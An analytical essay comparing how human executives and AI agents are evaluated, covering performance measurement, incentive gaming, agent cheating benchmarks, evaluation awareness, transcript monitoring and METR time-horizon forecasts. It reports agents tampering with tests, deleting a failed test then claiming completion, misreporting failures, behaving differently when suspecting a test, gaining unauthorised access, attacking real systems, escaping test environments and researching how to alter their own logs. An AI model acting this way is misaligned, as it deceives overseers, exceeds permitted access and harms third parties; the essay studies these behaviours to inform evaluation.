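*Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli, 1988) defines maximum performance as how people perform when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only for a short time. The researchers created these conditions by asking supermarket cashiers to ring up a standard load of groceries as fast as they could without making mistakes. They measured typical performance by the speeds that checkout scanners recorded during ordinary shifts. The correlation between the two speeds was only .14 among new cashiers and .32 among experienced ones.

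If test speed and work speed are both normally distributed, then in about 60% of pairs of experienced cashiers, the one who was faster in the test was also faster at work. For new cashiers, this was true of about 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Measurement error would lower the correlations between the two speeds, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger.

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) connects this distinction with an older one between types of selection test. Tests of knowledge and skill correspond to maximum performance, and measures of motivation to typical performance. On this view, a few days of exercises at an assessment centre should mostly show what a candidate can do. A chief executive's job lasts for years, and much of it happens in conversations that no director hears.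 A board therefore also needs to know what the candidate will bother to do, but it has no routine data on this comparable to checkout scanner records for cashiers.

### Rewarding output while hoping for maintenance

Trying harder during a test does little harm if everyone knows that the result shows best performance. A permanent measure with money attached can do more harm, because it changes what people work on. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995, updated from a 1975 article), the management scholar Steven Kerr observes that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". For example, universities hope for good teaching but reward research, and companies hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings.

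Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, turned a similar idea into an economic model. Suppose a plant manager divides her week between output, which head office can measure, and maintenance, which it can't. She will happily work 40 hours for her salary, after which each extra hour is more tiring than the last, and an hour of one task tires her as much as an hour of the other. If she cares only about pay and fatigue, she will do both tasks only if:

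extra pay per hour of output = extra pay per hour of maintenance

Head office can't pay for maintenance that it can't measure, so any bonus for output, however small, draws all her hours to output. To get both tasks done, head office has to pay her a fixed salary with no bonus. She then has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as head office asks.

Say an hour of output is worth $100 to the company, and each of the first ten hours of maintenance is worth $300. On a fixed salary, an executive spends 30 hours on output and 10 on maintenance, worth a total of $6,000. With a bonus large enough to make her work 50 hours, she spends all 50 on output, which is worth $5,000, and the company also has to pay the bonus.

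The model can therefore explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. It exaggerates, though, because most plant managers care whether their machines break down and would not abandon maintenance for a trivial bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also use the model to study how firms should divide tasks into jobs. A company could pay one person by output and pay another a salary to do maintenance. It can't split a chief executive's job this way, because the job is to decide how much output to give up for maintenance.

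Better measures may not be enough either. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticises later research on management control for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour.

### What finance chiefs would give up for a quarter

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To avoid bumpy earnings, 78% said they would sacrifice long-term value, with 52% willing to give up a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small sacrifice in value.

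These are questionnaire answers, so they don't show how much value companies lost. But the admissions are unflattering, and executives had little reason to invent them. The maintenance answer is an especially serious problem for judging executives by a single year's profit.

The executives said they wanted to meet targets mainly to keep investors' confidence and support the share price. More than three-quarters also agreed that managers' concern for their reputation played a part, and bonuses seemed to matter much less. If so, the fixed salary in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would remove only some of the temptation, because an executive on a fixed salary still wants to keep the job and be a candidate for the next one.

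### Three different problems with an agent's score

When testers assess people, they mostly worry that the test shows those people at their best. An agent's test score can mislead in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Under-elicitation means the test doesn't show everything the agent can do. The harness may give the agent poor tools or too few turns, and agents sometimes give up with plenty of budget left. The score is then lower than the agent's maximum performance, and testers can often raise the score by improving the harness.

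In reward hacking, an agent pursues the score instead of the task. For example, it might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. The score is then too high, at least until someone reads the record of the run.

Evaluation awareness means that the agent treats the situation as a test. If the agent changes its behavior because of this, the score may accurately reflect its behavior in the test but be a poor guide to what it will do at work.

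### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the 20 models, with figures from Gray Swan and from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

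| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences near the top mean little. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 25 scenarios, a model could score 4.0% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to use the model, and the company can check it in the results Gray Swan publishes for each environment. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

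Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A plant manager who meets a cost target by cancelling another department's deliveries does something similar, and it isn't obvious whether that is gaming or just bad management.

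Cheating can raise scores a lot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models for the security company Dreadnode on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating lowered the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models seemed to cheat more when given the instructions, but the 1,518 runs work out to one per model, task and set of instructions, so a couple of unlucky runs could explain this.

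Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the two models tied at 4.1%. Both benchmarks tempt the agent to cheat, so neither result estimates how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

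*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring typical performance. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. At that 2% rate, an agent that handled 50 sessions a week would seriously mislead its employer about once a week.

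### When the agent suspects a test

Recent models often recognise tests. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcripts, and a model judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

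The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't report how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of the transcripts can't tell whether to trust the audit less, or by how much.

Peralice tried to measure the effect directly. In one environment that tempts agents to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment.

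If the effect is general, it could badly distort a safety test. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent takes its situation for a test. Then:

cheating rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will cheat in about 10% of them. If it wrongly suspects a test in 10% of its real work, it will cheat there about 31% of the time. The true gap could be larger, because the agent may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra sentence.

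Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An executive who believes an emergency is a drill may behave similarly, but executives seldom have reason to doubt that their customers are real.

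So nobody can correct a test score by assuming that agents always behave better when they suspect a test. Even for models that behaved better than Mythos 5, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Testers can vary the signs that an agent is being tested while keeping everything else the same, as peralice did. A psychologist couldn't do this with a chief executive, because the executive would notice the assessors.

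### Why agents do it

The usual explanation of executives' gaming doesn't apply directly to agents, which have no salary to raise or career to protect. The closest thing to pay is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a faulty scorer gives a cheat a high score, training makes the model more likely to cheat.

Some experiments show that training can make cheating a habit. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a model to seek reward, and Faisal describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These experiments don't show how much of the cheating by ordinary models comes from training.

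Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Some may have taken the instruction as permission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Agents then worked on a new problem with no shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This fits Kerr's argument, because the agents seem to have learned what was really rewarded from what the reviewers accepted.

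Simple self-interest explains other evidence less well. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gather information for the group, whereas an executive who wants a bonus would rarely give it up to help colleagues earn theirs.

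Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents involving the company's own models to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and poor operational security. The first two describe what the models did more than why they did it. Evidence about agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues found can contain invalid excuses.

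The causes are uncertain, but they suggest that a company can't remove a bonus to stop an agent from gaming a measure, because agents don't get bonuses. The closest equivalent to a fixed salary is a measure that developers never use in training. Even that gives limited protection, since a model trained on hundreds of other scorers may have learned to look for weaknesses in any scorer.

### What a complete log is worth

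A developer can record every command an agent runs and every message it sends, whereas most of an executive's conversations leave no record. Gaming may therefore matter less for agents, because evaluators can catch it afterwards. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. People then checked every successful cheat the tool reported, but NIST warns that it may have missed some.

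Logs are also better evidence than the agent's own account. When UK AISI tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

But someone still has to find the relevant part of the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that identified three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. The fourth case dated from January and came to light in August. The logs were still an advantage, because nobody could go back in August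 to search a chief executive's phone calls from January.

Logs may become less informative as agents improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let one model monitor another are weakening. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to alter the records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. Developers therefore need to keep logs where the agent can't change them.

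Even a complete and accurate log may not show whether an executive decision was meant to game a target. Suppose an agent running a company cuts research spending in the last week of a quarter and narrowly meets its profit target. The log will show the cut and probably a sensible reason for it. Many research projects deserve to be cut, and a human finance chief could give the same reason.

An evaluator can check an agent's stated reason by restarting the agent from a copy saved the week before and running it 50 times with the profit target in its instructions and 50 times without. If the agent cuts research in 40 of the runs with the target and only 5 of the runs without it, the target caused most of the cuts, whatever the agent wrote. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal had to rely on what executives told them. But the replay can miss the target's effect if the agent recognises it as a test and leaves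 the research budget alone in all 100 runs.

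## What forecasters infer from scores on shorter tasks

Outside simulations, the only agents known to make executive decisions so far run a few small shops, a café and some very young online businesses. Forecasters who want to know when agents will be fit to run larger companies therefore mostly extrapolate from tests of shorter tasks, usually in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the best-known of these measures, METR's time horizon.

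### From human times to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a task's length. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or how long someone took when checking the task.

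Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, and b sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

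The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very fast. Kwa and colleagues put the best models of early 2025 at around 110 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (interval 8.5 to 55 hours). That interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two estimates alone don't show which model was better. The intervals are wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more,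 and one more success or failure among those five changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

In November 2026, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

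The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis of METR's data while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about four months at the recent pace, so this uncertainty matters less to a forecaster than to a company deciding what to delegate today.

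### From 50% to 99%

A board wants a chief executive who succeeds much more than half the time. The curve also implies a horizon for 99% success. By the formula above, the odds of success (successes per failure) are (h ÷ t)^b. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and a 99% success rate means odds of 99. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly true of GPT-5. Then:

5^b = 4, so b ≈ 0.86

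99% horizon = h ÷ 99^(1/b) ≈ h ÷ 207

If this holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon is about 12 minutes.

METR doesn't report 99% horizons, explaining that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks or a different curve could change the answer a lot. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) warned that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. These failures tend to flatten the curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. If the 80% horizon were really a third of the 50% horizon, the same calculation would put the 99% horizon at 1/38 of the 50% horizon, or about an hour for the same model.

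*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another possibility, that success decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time. The success rate on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1/69 of h. For a model that can do a week's work half the time, that is 35 minutes. So the true 99% horizon for such a model is probably between ten minutes and an hour, but nobody has measured it.

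METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow much the same trend as the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so. If that is right, models would eventually reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length, some time after they reach 50%. The 99% horizon would have to grow by a factor of 207 to match the current 50% horizon, which takes 7.7 doublings, or about 28 months at 3.6 months each. A model would then complete week-long software tasks 99% of the time a little over two years after another model first completed them half the time. By the rule of three, a company would still need about 300 trials without a failure to confirm that reliability.

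### Tidy tasks and automatic scores

All the tasks in METR's standard suite are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which usually involves other people and has no automatic score. In its original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they performed substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

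The people who maintain software also apply a stricter standard than automatic tests do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

That could drastically change a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every length, even an agent that passed nearly every one-minute task would score below 50% by their standard, so it would have no 50% horizon. The real effect is surely smaller, because short changes leave less room for bad style and maintainers also reject a good deal of code written by people. But a horizon still depends heavily on who does the grading, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

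Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November tests that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. "Useful" is a demanding standard, and many evaluations designed by people would fail it too. Still, designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, which is closer to an executive's work than fixing a program is.

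Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor also said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, so their time horizons could rise even if they improve slowly at the work executives do.

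### From software tasks to an executive's job

Anyone who uses these scores to predict when agents can do executive work has to assume that the tasks sample the relevant skill, that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty, that an agent that succeeds on separate tasks will also succeed in a role, and that the trend in scores will continue.

One objection to the assumption about skill is that the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. None requires an agent to persuade a union or notice that a deputy is hiding bad news. In partial reply, METR measured other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for management is a thousandth of the horizon for software, it would take ten doublings, or three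 years at the recent pace, to reach today's software horizon.

This reply is stronger than it may look, because even a huge gap in level delays the forecast date by only a few years. But it assumes that the horizon for management is also doubling, which nobody has shown. Researchers can only measure horizons on tasks with a clear pass mark, so the fields they have measured are probably not representative. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify, because developers can use automatic checks to train models in programming and mathematics.

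*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI. But the relationship has a notable kink for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. This is a problem for measuring dependability, because the 99% horizon of 12 minutes calculated above falls in this range.

Executive decisions fit the assumption about length much worse than software tasks do. A director can vote to close a plant in a few seconds, but analysts may spend six weeks preparing the proposal, and by Jaques's time-span the decision lasts six or seven years. It isn't clear which of these an evaluator should use as the task's length. Experience makes this harder, because a chief executive who knows the industry may see in ten minutes what a newcomer would need a month to work out. METR's human times come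 from people new to the task, whom METR compares to newly hired staff or freelancers. An agent with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day.

### Forty good hours and one good week

METR's long tasks are single pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. This partly addresses the worry that task scores ignore how the parts of a job fit together, since an agent can't finish one of METR's long tasks without keeping track of what it has already tried.

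But an executive's week contains many separate duties as well as long projects, and doing each duty fairly well may not be enough. By the curve above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds at a one-hour task about 96% of the time. If a week consisted of forty such tasks with independent results, the agent would complete them all only about 20% of the time. It would have a 50% chance of completing a single 40-hour task, presumably because it can go back and repair its mistakes. Executives can repair some mistakes, such as an error in a draft budget, but not others, such as a bad promise to a lender.

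Early mistakes can also spoil later work that looks competent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff and graded it by the standard for employees. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It can run an experiment and write up the results, but it didn't connect the missing answers with its own set-up.

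Companies can respond by giving an agent only the parts of a job that it does well and having people or other agents check the rest, much as factories redesigned work around machines. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Redesigning jobs this way could let agents take over a large part of middle management. It is less convincing for a chief executive, because much of that job is deciding how the other parts should fit together.

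### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will grow from one working week to a working month in about seven months, and to a working year in about 20 months, around mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. At the recent pace, models will reach a one-month horizon nearly three years early.

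People who expected the growth to slow have so far been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the faster growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and attributed it to the rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training made up a sizeable part of all computing costs. The argument is sensible, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

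For executive work, the more serious objection is that the growth may depend on rapid feedback. A developer can check a program in seconds and use the result to train the next model. Finding out whether a model had chosen the right plant to close would take years, and there would be far fewer examples. One reply is that people become good executives without thousands of clear examples, so a more capable model might also learn from less evidence. But Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that many experienced executives may have less strategic skill than they think, and an agent that learned from them would have the same problem.

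### How forecasts use these scores

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. In November 2026, its members moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including the work of chief executives, will arrive before 2028.

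The biggest single influence on the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not a time horizon. As Lifland and colleagues summarise it, Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

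They combined several methods. One extrapolates the growth in how much faster researchers say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, and gives late 2027. Two others extrapolate "research taste", roughly skill at choosing which experiments to run, and the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the framework for that index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The group's own model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

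Several of these methods draw on the same reports from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR was more cautious about the latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, than the forecast might suggest. In pre-release tests, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

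Research taste is a real kind of judgment, and the group is right to model it separately. But a researcher who picks a bad experiment often finds out within days. None of the methods just described measures how well AI manages people or makes decisions whose results come late. The forecast for white-collar work seems to rest on the idea that automated researchers would soon build AI that is better at everything else. That could happen, but faster research wouldn't make the savings from a plant closure arrive any sooner, so those researchers would need a way to teach executive judgment without waiting for results.

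Epoch AI tests models directly on its own work tasks, which provides a useful check on forecasts based on benchmark scores. On average, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the points in Epoch's rubrics. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the jobs, because models may meet the easy points first, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees. Epoch's Anson Ho, who had earlier tried to automate his own job and seen AI fail every task, still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

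### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for work that its researchers actually needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents that they use, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often the agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
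|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. This gap is a reason not to use one number for a whole role, even one as specialised as AI research.

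OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. They probably kept the work they thought agents would do badly, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for all the department's work. The change since March is harder to interpret because, as agents improve, people tend to give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down while ability rises. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the comparison.

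These success rates are far below what one would expect from METR's horizons. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a working week in METR's tests. A curve through two points is crude. The human times also aren't equivalent, because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

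The same rough method suggests that the agents' dependability improved much less than their average success. From March to October, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, but the 80% horizon only from 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reporting that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' charts imply. Naam also finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's, when matched by model.

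If Naam is right, METR's expectation that high-reliability horizons will keep pace with the 50% horizon may fail in ordinary work, even if it holds on benchmarks. The 28-month delay between 50% and 99% would then be an underestimate. However, the benchmark half of Naam's comparison is an estimate, because it converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons. Naam also considers the objections that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam urges Anthropic to publish similar figures, which could help settle the second objection.

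By OpenAI's figures, agents roughly doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled it on the longer ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said people are still central to AI development. Both are consistent with agents doing a rapidly growing share of the work while people decide what the work should be.

### Boards hire people on weak evidence too

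The best argument against demanding much more evidence about agents is that boards have little evidence about the people they appoint. A board may choose a chief executive after a few interviews and a look at past results, which depend heavily on luck. Structured interviews correlate only about .42 with later job performance, and boards don't always use them. By that standard, an agent that had done well in hundreds of simulated companies might look better tested than a human candidate.

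But the .42 comes from studies that followed people into their jobs, so a board that uses an interview has some idea of how far to trust it, at least for the kinds of job that researchers have studied. Nobody has measured the correlation between an agent's time horizon and how well it runs a business. That correlation might be higher than .42, but a predictor is easier to use sensibly when its strength is known, even if it is weak.

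Interviews are also more informative for people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a complicated merger clearly will usually notice an absurd number in a report. AI abilities are more uneven, as the scores of 79% and 25% on two kinds of research work show, so good performance in one area is weaker evidence of good performance in another. This is probably the best reason to test agents on more kinds of work than anyone would test a human candidate on.

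People also have the advantage of a track record. A candidate for chief executive has usually run something smaller for years, and former colleagues can describe what happened when things went wrong. An agent can build a record faster, since thousands of companies may use the same model at once. But if most of that work is writing code or answering customers, the record is weak evidence of how well the agent would run a company. By the time the model has a useful record of running companies, its developer may have replaced it.

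Liability is a weaker reason than it appears. Companies can sue or dismiss executives, but they can seldom recover a very large loss from one person's savings. The threat matters mainly because it makes people careful beforehand, and it isn't clear that anything similar works on an agent, although it does work on developers. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. If developers had to pay for some of the damage their agents did in executive posts, they would have a strong reason to test those agents properly, and boards could reasonably ask for less evidence of their own.

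A flaw shared by many copies of an agent is a different problem because it hardly affects a single company's decision. Suppose one in ten candidates, human or AI, has a hidden weakness that will eventually ruin a company. If a thousand companies each hire a different person, about a hundred will be ruined, and the number is very unlikely to exceed 150. If they all appoint the same agent, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be ruined and a 90% chance that none will. Each board faces the same 10% risk either way, so it has little reason to pay for extra tests, while lenders, pension funds and governments have a much stronger one.

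Better evidence about an agent is also cheap because the agent can be copied. Everyone who might appoint it can use the same test results, whereas a search for a chief executive produces information about only one person. If a thousand companies shared the cost of 300 CEO-Bench runs, each would pay about $116.
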